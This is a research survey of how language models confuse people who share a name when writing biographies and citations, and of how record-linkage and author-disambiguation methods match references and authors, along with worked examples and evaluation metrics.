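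A simplified calculation shows how easily a list of publications could go wrong. Suppose that three researchers share a name, and that 60%, 30% and 10% of the papers under that name in the training data are theirs. If a model listed five papers by drawing each at random from that pool, the chance that all five had the same author would be

$$0.6^5 + 0.3^5 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.08.$$

The list would mix people 92% of the time. Real models do better than random draws because, after listing a paper on superconductors, they are more likely to list another on the same subject. This helps separate a physicist from a surgeon with the same name, but it helps little when the namesakes work in the same field.

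### True statements that make a false biography

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) appears to be the first systematic test of this kind of blending. It used 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared on average by 4.6 people with their own pages. For each name, a search program retrieved five 100-word passages, which covered about 2.2 of those people on average. Five models then wrote biographies, with instructions to use only those passages and cite them. The test therefore measures how models handle passages about different people with the same name, not whether they confuse those people when writing from memory.

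Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer of that name was born in 1936, and a different Dick Hanley, a man in American football, died in 1970. A reader would conclude that one person had died in his thirties. Another biography began with John Hemming, a historian of the Incas, then gave him the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third.

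Ordinary fact-checking misses these errors. FActScore, a common measure, splits a text into individual facts and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. Every fact in the Hemming biography is true of someone named John Hemming, so the biography scores 100%.

Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the real person who best matches each group and checks the group against that person's page alone. For a text with *n* facts,

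$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ has support in } C], \qquad \text{D-FActScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{a \in A_i}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ has support in } C_i].$$

Here *C* is all of Wikipedia, $A_i$ is one group of facts, and $C_i$ is the page of the person matched to that group. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Imagine two researchers called Maria Costa, a chemist and a historian. A model writes four sentences, with one fact in each: "Maria Costa grew up in Porto. She studies batteries. She joined the University of Lisbon in 1991. She wrote a history of the spice trade." The first three facts are true only of the chemist and the last only of the historian. Some source supports each fact, so FActScore is 100%. But a reader would assume all four sentences describe one woman. The chemist is the best match, with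 three of the four facts, so D-FActScore is 75%. If the last sentence began "Another Maria Costa, a historian, wrote", the facts would form two groups and both scores would be 100%.

Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Biographies a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
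| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns give averages per text. Llama's texts almost always looked like one biography but drew on an average of 1.7 people. Llama scored higher than Tulu, another open model, on FActScore because it copied the passages more faithfully, but lower on D-FActScore because it was worse at keeping the people separate. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

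When GPT-3.5 scored the results for all 500 names, Llama 2 70B did little better than the 13B version, at 86.4% to 86.0%. The automatic scoring was also lenient. It gave Llama 2 13B 86.4% on the texts that the annotators scored at 78.4%.

When the passages covered several people but the model wrote about only one, it chose the person with the most-viewed Wikipedia page 45% to 55% of the time, roughly what chance would give with two candidates. A person's fame may therefore influence a model less when it works from documents than when it answers from memory.

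D-FActScore counts every fact equally, which is a weakness when it is applied to scholarship. If one of the 20 facts in a biography is a namesake's book, the score falls by only five points, although the book may be the one fact that matters for credit.

### Blending people in search results

Chiang and Lee's findings show that search doesn't remove the problem, since their models had search results. Search may even introduce a namesake that the model would not have thought of. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) studied this with 36,098 questions about names that several Wikipedia pages share, including names of places and organisations. The questions had an average of 2.92 correct answers, one for each person or thing with the name.

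Felix Grundy served in the United States Senate from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy served from 1929 to 1930. When asked when Senator Grundy served, Llama 2 7B combined them into one senator who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-3.5 gave only the dates from the 1800s, without specifying which Grundy. GPT-4 named both men and gave the correct dates for each.

Lee and colleagues call a response complete if it gives every valid answer with the full name of the person it belongs to. A merged response gives several answers without separating the people, and a partial response covers only some of the people. An ambiguous response gives one answer without identifying the person. A model can also give no answer. Merged responses are the most misleading, but a partial or ambiguous one can also mislead a user who wanted to know about a different person with the same name.

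GPT-4 gave complete answers to about 38% of the questions, and to 58% after it had seen two worked examples. The models could find the facts but had trouble separating the entities. On a score that credits an answer only when it is paired with the right full name, all five models reached 0.70 to 0.80 when they had a single relevant document, but none got above 0.50 when they had documents about several entities.

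In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave later models 1,000 of these questions. A response passed only if it included every valid answer and no false one. With all the documents in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B passed on 54.2% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini on 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B on 41.2%. With no documents, none passed on more than 4.3%, because the models tended to give just one answer. These pass rates don't separate false merges from omissions, so they don't show how often the models mixed people up.

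The lesser-known namesake is at particular risk of being left out. In a further test, Wang and colleagues used 200 questions with two correct answers each. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had between one and three. As the imbalance grew, Llama's pass rate fell by up to eight points because the model more often left out the answer with less support. If search results contain ten pages about a famous W. Wang and one about an obscure W. Wang, the model may leave out the obscure one.

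Methods designed to resolve disagreement between sources can make this blending worse. Astute RAG groups documents that agree and answers from the most reliable group. This makes sense when only one answer can be right, but two pages giving different birth years for Michael Jordan may both be correct if one is about the basketball player and the other about the Berkeley professor. On the name questions, Astute RAG cut GPT-4o-mini's pass rate from 51.5% to 15%. Wang and colleagues raised it to 63% by giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate their answers.

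Research agents, which run many searches before they answer, have more chances to identify the wrong person. *SearchAuditor* (2026) describes a case in which the language model Kimi K2.6 had to identify someone from three biographical clues. It chose Peter Biar Ajak because of a search snippet, but the correct surname was Chikwe. The two names are different, so this is evidence of hasty identification rather than confusion between namesakes. The same haste could do more damage when the names match.

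*mimeo* (2026), a program that collects an expert's public work for AI agents to use, checks for namesakes before it gathers that work. It runs one web search and uses a model to judge whether the name is ambiguous. If so, the user picks the right person, or the run stops if it is unattended. This should prevent the program from combining an economist with a basketball coach of the same name, the example in its documentation. But the check relies on a single search, so it could easily miss a namesake whose pages rank low, as many researchers' pages do.

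*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) warns that choosing the best-scoring candidate is not enough while others remain plausible. Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to identify the right one. In the company filings studied in *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), for example, three people share the surname of the person of interest, and only a stable identifier distinguishes them.

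### Direct evidence on scholars

No published study seems to have asked models for the publications of researchers with common names and counted how many belonged to someone else. The closest is Kalhor and Mashhadi's *Remembering Unequally* (2025), which gave three models the names and fields of 1,596 researchers and asked them to list each researcher's co-authors from memory. Judged against OpenAlex, DeepSeek R1 did best, recovering 70% of the co-authors of highly cited researchers and 35% of those of less cited ones.

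Kalhor and Mashhadi acknowledge that the models may have confused authors who have common names, but they did not measure this. Their method could also hide such errors, because they removed lists that the databases did not support before scoring. This might have discarded answers in which a model listed a namesake's colleagues.

The scoring could hide such errors too. It compared only surnames and accepted any pair with a similarity above 0.6, which is loose enough for Wang to match Yang and Li to match Liu. OpenAlex also lists about 172 co-authors per researcher on average, so a wrong name has many chances to match. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, DeepSeek's results fell to 33% and 10%.

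Other studies suggest that the spelling of a name can influence which scholars a model recommends. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six open models for physicists whose careers resembled that of a given person. When that person was not famous, the models used cues in the name to suggest people of the same apparent gender or ethnicity. Barolo told Computer Weekly (*Can LLMs understand scientists?*) that the models also recommended "people with a similar looking name". This suggests that models can rely on a name when they have little information about a scholar's work, although recommending someone with a similar name is different from mistaking one person for another.

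In a follow-up, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) audited 22 models and found that web search improved the accuracy of Gemini's recommendations. In both audits, the models returned only names, which the researchers compared with physics publication records. An invented physicist called Wei Wang would probably pass this check, because real physicists have that name.

The most direct evidence comes from a task in which models judged existing records instead of writing about people. In *Beyond coauthorship*, two Claude models compared 372 pairs of similar author names, and both saw the same titles, venues and colleagues. The researchers had chosen borderline cases, each with at least two shared co-authors, so some disagreement was inevitable. But the models gave the same verdict on only 157 pairs, or 42%. Claude Sonnet was much readier to merge scholars, judging 154 pairs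 to be the same person, compared with 42 for Claude Haiku.

Models probably mix up scholars who share a name sometimes, but the rates from Wikipedia don't apply to scholars. Those tests were easier in that the passages had titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", while two physicists called W. Wang have no such labels. But the questions gave little beyond the ambiguous name, which made them harder than a question about a researcher that includes a university or a topic. The models tested were also mostly from 2023 and 2024. The risk is probably greatest for little-known researchers with a namesake in the same field, since neither the topic nor the model's memory would help much to tell them apart.

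## How does record linkage decide that two records describe the same work?

A checker identifies the work a reference cites by comparing the reference with records of real works and weighing the fields that agree against those that don't. The standard method comes from research on matching birth and marriage records. In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (1959) used a computer to match 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 against 114,471 marriages registered there between 1946 and 1955. They wanted to follow Canadian families over time, partly to study hereditary disease. The records had no code identifying each couple, and in about a tenth of the true pairs the two records disagreed on at least one surname, first initial or birthplace.

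Newcombe and colleagues gave more weight to a match on a rare value than to a match on a common one. If two records both list British Columbia as the couple's birthplace, that is weak evidence that they belong together, because so many people there were born in the province, but it is strong evidence if both list Switzerland for the husband and New Zealand for the wife. The researchers checked about a fifth of the files and found that their method had identified 98.3% of the true links and that 0.7% of the links it made were wrong.

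### The weight of a field

Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter (1969), two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, turned this approach into a general theory in *A Theory for Record Linkage*. They describe each field with two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same thing. It is usually close to 1, but errors lower it. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe different things, and it is usually small.

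The ratio of these chances shows how far an agreement should change the odds of a match, and a similar ratio covers disagreements. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into weights that can be added:

$$w_{\text{agree}} = \log_2\frac{m}{u}, \qquad w_{\text{disagree}} = \log_2\frac{1-m}{1-u}.$$

Each positive point of weight doubles the odds that two records describe the same work, and each negative point halves them. A missing field has a weight of zero, which suits generated references because models omit fields more often than they invent them.

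Multiplying the prior odds (the odds before any comparison) by the ratio for each field gives the odds that two records match. Suppose a generated reference has the right title and year but the wrong first author, and one of 1,000 candidate records describes the cited paper. The prior odds for any one record are then 1 to 999. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Comparison | Odds multiplied by | Weight |
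|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.95 | 0.0001 | Agrees | 9,500 | +13.2 |
| First author's surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | Disagrees | 0.05 | −4.3 |
| Year | 0.90 | 0.05 | Agrees | 18 | +4.2 |

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{999} \times 9{,}500 \times 0.05 \times 18 \approx 8.6$$

Odds of 8.6 to 1 are a probability of about 0.90, so the cited work very probably exists and the reference credits it to the wrong first author. Ordinary record linkage would treat the surname mismatch as noise outweighed by the other fields. But people studying misattribution are looking for this error, so a program should report the field that disagrees as well as the match.

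### Accept, reject or ask a person

Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds for the total weight. A pair above the upper one is a link, a pair below the lower one is a non-link, and anything in between is a "possible link" for a person to check. The user chooses the acceptable rates of two errors, linking records that don't match and rejecting records that do. Fellegi and Sunter prove that, for those rates, ranking pairs by the ratio of *m* to *u* leaves the fewest for human review.

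The error rates apply to each pair, so a low rate can be misleading when a reference has many candidates. If a checker wrongly links one non-matching pair in 1,000, and each reference has 999 wrong candidates, it will make about one false link per reference.

The thresholds can also depend on how serious mistakes are, an idea that Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, trace to Tepping (1968). Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a human check and a loss of 20 to a wrong decision. Accepting the reference in the example has an expected loss of about 2, because there is a 10% chance that the records don't match. Rejecting it has an expected loss of about 18, so a human check is the best choice.

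That person would probably notice the wrong author. But if the venue also agreed, with *m* at 0.90 and *u* at 0.01, the odds would rise to about 770 to 1 and the expected loss from accepting the reference would fall to about 0.03, so the program would accept it without a human check. People are therefore less likely to notice a wrong author when the rest of the reference is more complete.

### Why a rare surname counts for more

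In the example, *u* is the same for every surname, but a shared rare name is better evidence than a shared common one. If a fraction *f* of authors have a certain name, two records of the same author will both have it with a chance of about *f*. Two records of different authors will both have it with a chance of about *f*². The weight for agreeing on that name is therefore

$$\log_2\frac{f}{f^2} = \log_2\frac{1}{f}.$$

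Agreement on a name shared by one author in 100 is worth 6.6 points, and agreement on a name shared by one in 100,000 is worth 16.6. Binette and Steorts mention a count of 15,980 papers by a "J. Lee" among 15.3 million in MEDLINE, a biomedical index. That is about one paper in 960, so agreement on "J. Lee" is worth roughly 10 points.

These frequencies should come from names as they appear in the records. Converting Chinese names into Latin letters makes different names identical, which raises *f* and lowers the weight. The adjustment helps identify the work, but it can't show which J. Lee wrote it.

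### Which records to compare

Comparing every record in one file with every record in another soon becomes impractical, since two files of 100,000 records each produce ten billion pairs. Blocking reduces the number by comparing only records that have something in common. For this, Newcombe and colleagues used Soundex, a code made from the first letter of a name and three digits, which often gives similar-sounding names the same code. Ayad and Ayot, for example, are both A300.

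If blocking separates two records, the program treats them as a non-match, however well the other fields agree. This accounted for nearly all the links that Newcombe and colleagues missed. Spelling differences changed a Soundex code in about 1.6% of true pairs, while the weights caused only one missed link in a sample of 2,174. Newcombe and colleagues estimated that two extra passes through the files, each ignoring one spouse's surname code, would cut the 1.6% to about 0.16%.

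The choice of block matters just as much for references. A checker that looks only at papers by the named first author would miss the real paper in the worked example and may report the reference as invented. Searching by title would find it, and a second search by author and year could catch references with badly altered titles.

Some systems use fixed rules instead of weights. *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata* (2025) links references from Crossref to records in OpenCitations, an open citation index. It matches by DOI first and, if that fails, compares the year, volume and page or article number. This suits references that people copied from real articles, but volume and page numbers are among the details that GPT-4.1 got wrong most often in Niimi's test.

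### How similar is similar enough?

Two fields can agree without being identical. One common measure, edit distance, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Binette and Steorts cite a scanned list of war victims from El Salvador, on which the surname Ramos became "Rmaos". The edit distance is 2, so a program can still recognise the name. They recommend a different measure, Jaro–Winkler, for strings of fewer than nine characters.

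A program can sort similarity into levels such as "identical", "close" and "different", each with its own *m* and *u*. The boundaries between levels are hard to set, especially for names. Wang and Yang are different surnames, though they differ by only one letter. The titles "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks" are also only four insertions apart, but they belong to separate publications.

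### Finding *m* and *u* without an answer key

Usually nobody has labelled which pairs match, so the user has to estimate *m* and *u* without labels. One of Fellegi and Sunter's methods uses outside information about how common each value is and how often people record it wrongly. The other uses only the two files and needs at least three fields. Three fields that either agree or disagree give eight possible patterns. The patterns' shares add up to 1, so counting them gives seven independent numbers. Assuming that the fields are independent, Fellegi and Sunter use these numbers to solve for seven unknowns: three values of *m*, three of *u* and the share of pairs that match.

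Most later work uses the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Winkler and Jaro introduced to record linkage separately in the late 1980s. It starts with rough guesses for the unknowns and uses them to calculate the probability $p_i$ that each pair *i* matches. It then updates *m* and *u* for each field:

$$m = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,g_i}{\sum_i p_i}, \qquad u = \frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i (1-p_i)},$$

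where $g_i$ is 1 if the field agrees in that pair and 0 if it doesn't. The share of matches becomes the average of the $p_i$. The algorithm repeats these steps until the numbers settle.

In effect, EM sorts pairs into two groups with different patterns of agreement, but neither group will necessarily contain the true matches. If a file has many composite references that share an author and a venue with real papers, EM could put those pairs in the "match" group and estimate the wrong values.

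Even with ordinary data, the real error rates often differ from the target rates. Binette and Steorts describe how staff who matched the 1990 US census to a follow-up survey set the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs. Later researchers used a small set of labelled pairs to choose better thresholds, and the same method would be sensible for generated references.

### Where generated references break the assumptions

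Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent once we know whether the records match. For two different papers, this means chance agreement on the author must not make agreement on the venue more likely. Fellegi and Sunter recognised that real data might violate this assumption, but thought linkage would still work if the records contained enough information. Binette and Steorts report some support for this: methods that allow for dependence did better when the fields distinguished records poorly, but made little difference when the fields distinguished them well.

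This problem is worse with language models because they produce fields that fit together. In the false reference to a review of generative adversarial networks, GPT-4.1 combined Goodfellow's name with a journal that had published one of his papers on the subject. If *u* is 0.001 for the surname and 0.01 for the venue, the formula puts the chance of both agreeing by accident at one in 100,000. But if a model that has written an author's name then picks one of that author's real venues half the time, the true chance is one in 2,000. The formula therefore makes the odds of a match 50 times too high, which adds 5.6 points too many to the composite reference's score.

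Dependence between errors can also make the odds of a match too low. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, 74% of the references with a wrong author also had a wrong year. With the illustrative values of *m*, a true match would have both errors 0.5% of the time if they were independent, but 3.7% of the time at the 74% rate. The formula penalises the second error almost as if it were new evidence, so it may reject a garbled reference to a real paper, which the checker may then call invented.

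Fellegi and Sunter mention mistakes in reporting, coding, transcribing and keypunching. These often leave part of the original value intact, so "Rmaos" still looks like Ramos. But in its reference to the Switch Transformers paper, GPT-4.1 replaced Fedus and Zoph with correctly spelled names that look nothing like theirs, so no measure of spelling can recover the right ones.

Two of Fellegi and Sunter's smaller assumptions fail as well. When estimating weights for names, they assume that every name is equally likely to be misreported, but language models get more authors wrong on little-cited papers. They also assume that two records almost never contain the same error. But an invented paper can have its own entry in Google Scholar, and a checker that relied on that entry would find perfect agreement between two records of a paper that doesn't exist.

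*GhostCite* and similar surveys count references with no match as invented, so the reliability of their counts depends partly on the assumptions used in matching. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had language models supply the citations missing from 1,746 computational linguistics papers, then tried to match the models' references to records in Dimensions, a bibliographic database. Between 39.5% and 81.9% matched, depending on the model. The same procedure matched human references at a high rate, so the study attributes the gap to the models' behaviour, such as inventing or malforming references.

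That probably explains much of the gap. But the result for human references shows only that the procedure can match references despite human errors. It may miss some real papers that models described in unusual ways, so the share of references left unmatched is an unreliable measure of how many were invented.

### Looking beyond one pair

The 90% probability of a match in the worked example also came from considering each candidate record alone. If none of the other candidates has the right title, the probability rises to about 99% when the cited paper must be one of the 1,000 candidates, but it is about 89% when half of all references cite papers that aren't on the list. A checker therefore needs a rough estimate of how often models invent references.

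Judging pairs separately can also give contradictory results. A program may link A to B and B to C but decide that A and C are different. Binette and Steorts describe several ways to resolve this by grouping records into clusters, each of which should represent one work or person. The simplest puts all linked records together, so a composite reference could cause a false merge. The false Goodfellow reference, for example, resembles both the 2014 conference paper and the 2020 journal article, and could link their records. Correlation clustering instead tries to keep as many links as possible inside clusters and as many non-links as possible between them, so one bad link has less effect.

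Bayesian methods estimate the probability of different groupings instead of settling on one. Sadinle (2014) extended the Fellegi–Sunter approach to require that matches be consistent. Other researchers, including Steorts, stopped comparing pairs and treated each record as a possibly distorted copy of an unseen entity. These methods show how uncertain a grouping is, but they need a lot of computation. Binette and Steorts report that a faster version of Steorts's method can handle hundreds of thousands of records, which is still small for an index of scholarship.

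These methods still assume that each record describes one entity. A composite reference describes two or more works, or none, so the program has to put it in a cluster with other records or in a cluster of its own. Neither result shows where its parts came from. To find out, a checker would have to match the title, authors and venue separately, as Niimi did by hand.

### Language models as record matchers

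One can also show two records to a language model and ask whether they describe the same work, instead of calculating weights. Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2023), in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, tried this on papers listed in DBLP, an index of computer science publications. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported matches that are correct) and recall (the share of true matches found). With its best prompts and no training examples, GPT-4 scored 98.4% when matching DBLP to the Association for Computing Machinery's records and 89.8% when matching it to Google Scholar's messier ones. Smaller models trained on thousands of labelled pairs did better, at 99.1% and 94.3%.

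The wording of the question could greatly change a model's score. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini "Do the two publications match?", it scored 7.6% on the Google Scholar records, so it must have missed most of the true matches. When they asked whether the two publications "refer to the same real-world publication", it scored 86.1%. GPT-4's scores for the same two questions differed by less than two points.

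A larger model doesn't always help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The versions that read both records together scored about 95% on the DBLP–Google Scholar task at every size. On a set of film records, the precision of one type of matcher fell from 96.9% to 76.4% as the model grew. Zhang and colleagues explain that the larger models had learned to rely too much on titles, because the training data contained few different films with the same title. In the test, 28.7% of the non-matching pairs shared a title.

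Zhang and colleagues' main example is less convincing. Two records for *From Time to Time* list the same director, but the benchmark labels them as different films, and Zhang and colleagues say that the release years and durations differ. The durations are actually the same, since one record gives 95 minutes and the other 1 hour 35 minutes. The records probably describe one film, so some of the answers counted as errors for the larger models may be correct. A similar problem arises when a paper's preprint and journal version have different years.

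Language models have also done well at matching people and companies. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on records from sanctions lists and similar sources. The full dataset contains 755,540 pairs. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 99.0% and GPT-5.2 Pro 98.8%, compared with 91.3% for the project's existing rule-based program. All of these scores are inflated because 77% of the pairs match, so answering "same" every time would score 87%.

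The two approaches also tend to make different mistakes. The rule-based program found 99.4% of the matches, but with only 84.5% precision, so it made many false merges. Claude Opus 4.5 had 99.1% precision but found only 92.1% of the matches, so most of its errors were false splits. Language models had particular trouble with names in different alphabets, and sometimes treated a small error in a date as proof that two records did not match.

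None of these tests included references written by a language model, so the high scores don't show that models can match composite references correctly. The prompt that Smith and colleagues used could be risky for such references because it told the model to look for contradictions and to answer "same" if it found none. A composite reference that lists only an author and a venue may contradict nothing in a real paper's record.

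The sanctions data also include two men named Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. The rule-based program gave them a match score of 0.98. Only their addresses, ID numbers and fathers' names show that they are different people, and a reference to a scholarly paper contains none of these.

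## How do bibliographic databases tell authors with the same name apart?

*Web-Scale Academic Name Disambiguation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses counts from the academic search site AMiner to show why a database cannot sort papers by name alone. In January 2023, more than 10,000 authors on the site were named Yang Yang, and about one name in ten belonged to more than 100 people.

Databases therefore use the information around the name, such as co-authors, employers and subjects. Vetle Torvik and Neil Smalheiser built an early large system, Author-ity, for the biomedical index PubMed. *S2AND* (Subramanian, King and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, which runs Semantic Scholar, combined eight older test sets into a new one and trained an open program on it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built WhoIsWho, a larger test set drawn from AMiner.

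### From a shared name to separate people

Most systems begin with blocking, as in record linkage. S2AND compares two papers only if their authors share a surname and a first initial, so Yang Yang, Ying Yang and Y. Yang all go into one block. Author-ity follows the same rule but also allows some close variants, according to the *Author-ity 2009 PubMed author name disambiguated dataset*. If a researcher changes surname, or a William sometimes publishes as Bill, his or her papers can end up in two blocks, which the program never compares. Subramanian and colleagues list blocking errors among the problems they did not fully solve.

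Within a block, the program estimates how likely it is that each pair of papers has the same author. Author-ity compares middle initials, co-authors, affiliations, email addresses, journals, title words, medical subject headings and language. S2AND also checks whether one paper cites the other and how far their reference lists overlap. It compares topics using a neural network that converts each title and abstract into a list of numbers, giving related papers similar lists. Both systems account for how common the name is, for the same reason that record linkage gives a rare surname a higher match weight.

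S2AND learns how to combine these clues from pairs that people have labelled. Its first version relied too heavily on names, even when better evidence was available. Subramanian and colleagues corrected this by combining the model with a second one that ignores the spelling of the author's own name.

The last step uses the pairwise comparisons to group papers by author. S2AND starts with every paper in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose papers are most alike on average, until no two clusters are similar enough to join. Without averaging, a single misleading link could merge two people's papers. AMiner made this kind of error with two computer scientists named Yang Yang. Both had written with Yizhou Sun, and the shared co-author led the site to credit one of them with the other's paper. It also listed one Yang Yang as two people because that researcher had moved to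 another university after graduating.

AMiner receives more than 500,000 new papers a month, so it compares each one with existing profiles instead of sorting the whole collection again. The program must allow for no match, since a student's first paper has no profile to join. Mistakes accumulate because a wrongly assigned paper adds its co-authors and topics to the profile, which makes other papers by the wrong person look more plausible. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore treat finding and removing wrongly assigned papers as a separate task.

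### Why an average can hide the harm

Suppose that two people with the same name have written eight papers and two papers, and a database merges all ten into one profile. Pairwise precision is the share of pairs within a profile that really have the same author. Pairwise recall is the share of pairs by the same author that the system keeps together. Ten papers make 45 pairs, of which 28 join two papers by the first person and one joins the second person's two papers:

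$$\text{precision} = \frac{28 + 1}{45} \approx 0.64, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{29}{29} = 1.$$

Someone with 100 papers contributes 4,950 pairs and someone with two papers contributes one, so prolific authors dominate pairwise scores. B-cubed scores reduce this imbalance by giving each paper equal weight. If $K_i$ is the profile that contains paper *i*, and $A_i$ is the set of all papers by its real author, then for *N* papers

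$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|K_i \cap A_i|}{|K_i|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|K_i \cap A_i|}{|A_i|}.$$

Each of the first person's papers scores 8/10 for precision and each of the second person's scores 2/10, so the average is

$$\frac{8 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.2}{10} = 0.68.$$

Recall is again 1. Average precision is 0.68, which looks mediocre but tolerable, while precision for the second person's papers is only 0.20. Four-fifths of the profile is the first person's work, so a reader would probably credit the first person with everything.

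Now suppose the system makes the opposite mistake. It keeps the second person's papers separate but splits the first person's eight papers into two profiles of four.

| Score | All ten papers merged | Eight papers split into four and four |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise precision | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise recall | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Pairwise F1 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| B-cubed precision | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| B-cubed recall | 1.00 | 0.60 |
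| B-cubed F1 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The merge has a higher F1 than the split on both measures, even though the split credits nobody with another person's work. In *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026) argue that false merges deserve more weight because they are harder to correct. That seems right, since joining two clean profiles takes one decision, but separating a mixed one means checking every paper. They recommend choosing a system first by its B-cubed precision, then by how rarely its profiles mix people.

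Their measure of mixing averages $(g-1)/g$ over all profiles, where *g* is the number of people in a profile. The merged profile in the example scores 0.5, and would score the same if each person had written five papers. Evaluators can use the measure to detect a merge, but to see who loses most from it, they have to report results separately for authors with few papers.

Some databases already allow more splits to avoid merges. Dimensions leaves profiles separate when a match is uncertain, even if a researcher ends up with several.

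### How accurate are the main systems?

The highest published scores are for Author-ity. Lerchenmueller and Sorenson (2016), in *Author Disambiguation in PubMed*, tested it against the ID numbers that the US National Institutes of Health gives to grant applicants. They linked 36,987 funded scientists to 355,921 articles. When they excluded any profile or scientist with only one article, precision averaged 99.5% and recall 99.6%.

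These scores probably overstate the accuracy of whole profiles, because the test included only articles that acknowledged the scientists' grants. If Author-ity merged a funded scientist with an unfunded namesake, the test left out the namesake's papers and missed the error. The test could detect a merge only when both people had NIH grants. One such profile had nine articles by Sunil K. Ahuja and one by Seema Ahuja. Lerchenmueller and Sorenson's method gives it a precision of 90%, even though Seema Ahuja's only article in the test is in a profile that is mostly Sunil's.

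Counting people instead of articles also makes split identities easier to see. About 8% of the scientists had more than one Author-ity ID, and one scientist, listed as "Han J", had 16.

PubMed's own search engine uses a different program, which its developers designed to avoid false merges, where different people are wrongly combined. Liu, Islamaj Doğan and colleagues (2013), in *Author Name Disambiguation for PubMed*, compared it with an earlier leading system on random pairs of papers that they checked by hand. False merges fell from 10.1% to 2.2% of pairs, but false splits rose from 1.8% to 7.7%, so the total error rate fell by only two points.

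S2AND's average B-cubed F1 was 90.0% on seven test sets, compared with 78.4% for the hand-written rules that Semantic Scholar used at the time. To test it on unfamiliar data, Subramanian and colleagues trained it without examples from the set it was being tested on. The scores ranged from 71.0% on an AMiner set of mostly Chinese names to 96.3% on a set of mathematics papers with mostly Western names. When they trained it on the mathematics papers alone, it scored 48.7% on the AMiner set. A high score in one field or country therefore does not reliably predict accuracy elsewhere.

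WhoIsWho was designed to be difficult. It covers more than 1,000 names, 70,000 authors and a million papers, and about 87% of the names are Chinese. More than ten annotators each spent about 24 working months on it. When the best program sorted papers from scratch, its pairwise precision was 83.1% and its recall 96.4%, for an F1 of 89.2%, so most of its errors came from grouping together papers by different people. When it assigned new papers to existing profiles, its F1 was 93.5%, weighted toward authors with more papers to assign. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also checked 100 recent assignments on the live site and found that 90 were right.

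Even this test set underrepresents the people most at risk. It started with authors who had an h-index of at least five (at least five papers with five or more citations each) because well-known authors tend to have cleaner profiles, but that choice leaves out many researchers at the start of their careers.

### When the name carries too little information

Chinese names are hard to tell apart. The 100 most common surnames cover about 87% of the population, according to She and colleagues, and most people have no middle name or initial to distinguish them. Converting the names into Latin letters makes more of them identical. By one count that She and colleagues cite, the most prolific author in the world in 2011 was "Y. Wang", with 11 papers a day, a profile that must have combined the work of hundreds of people.

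She and her colleagues tested how much the conversion harms disambiguation by running one program twice on their collection of Chinese physics papers, once with names in characters and once in Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling. The program treats two authors with the same name as one person if they share a co-author, have similar affiliations, write on very similar topics or cite each other. In both runs, it resolved by far the most names through shared co-authors.

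On 80 pairs of papers that two Chinese speakers had checked, F1 was 0.89 for names in Chinese characters and 0.88 for names in Pinyin. She and her colleagues conclude that the method works equally well with both. But the test could not detect most of the errors that Pinyin causes, because all 80 pairs were by authors whose names were identical in Chinese characters, so none involved two names that become identical only after conversion. Precision did fall from 1.0 to 0.953 with Pinyin, though with so few pairs, that amounts to two false merges.

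Across the full collection, the program identified 106,411 people when names were in Chinese characters but only 99,222 when names in the same papers were in Pinyin, a drop of nearly 7%. The program probably merged many of the 7,189 missing people with others by mistake, though not necessarily all, because the topic threshold also differed between the two versions. Pinyin can also cause errors in matching co-authors, since an apparently shared co-author may be two people whose names are spelled the same in Pinyin.

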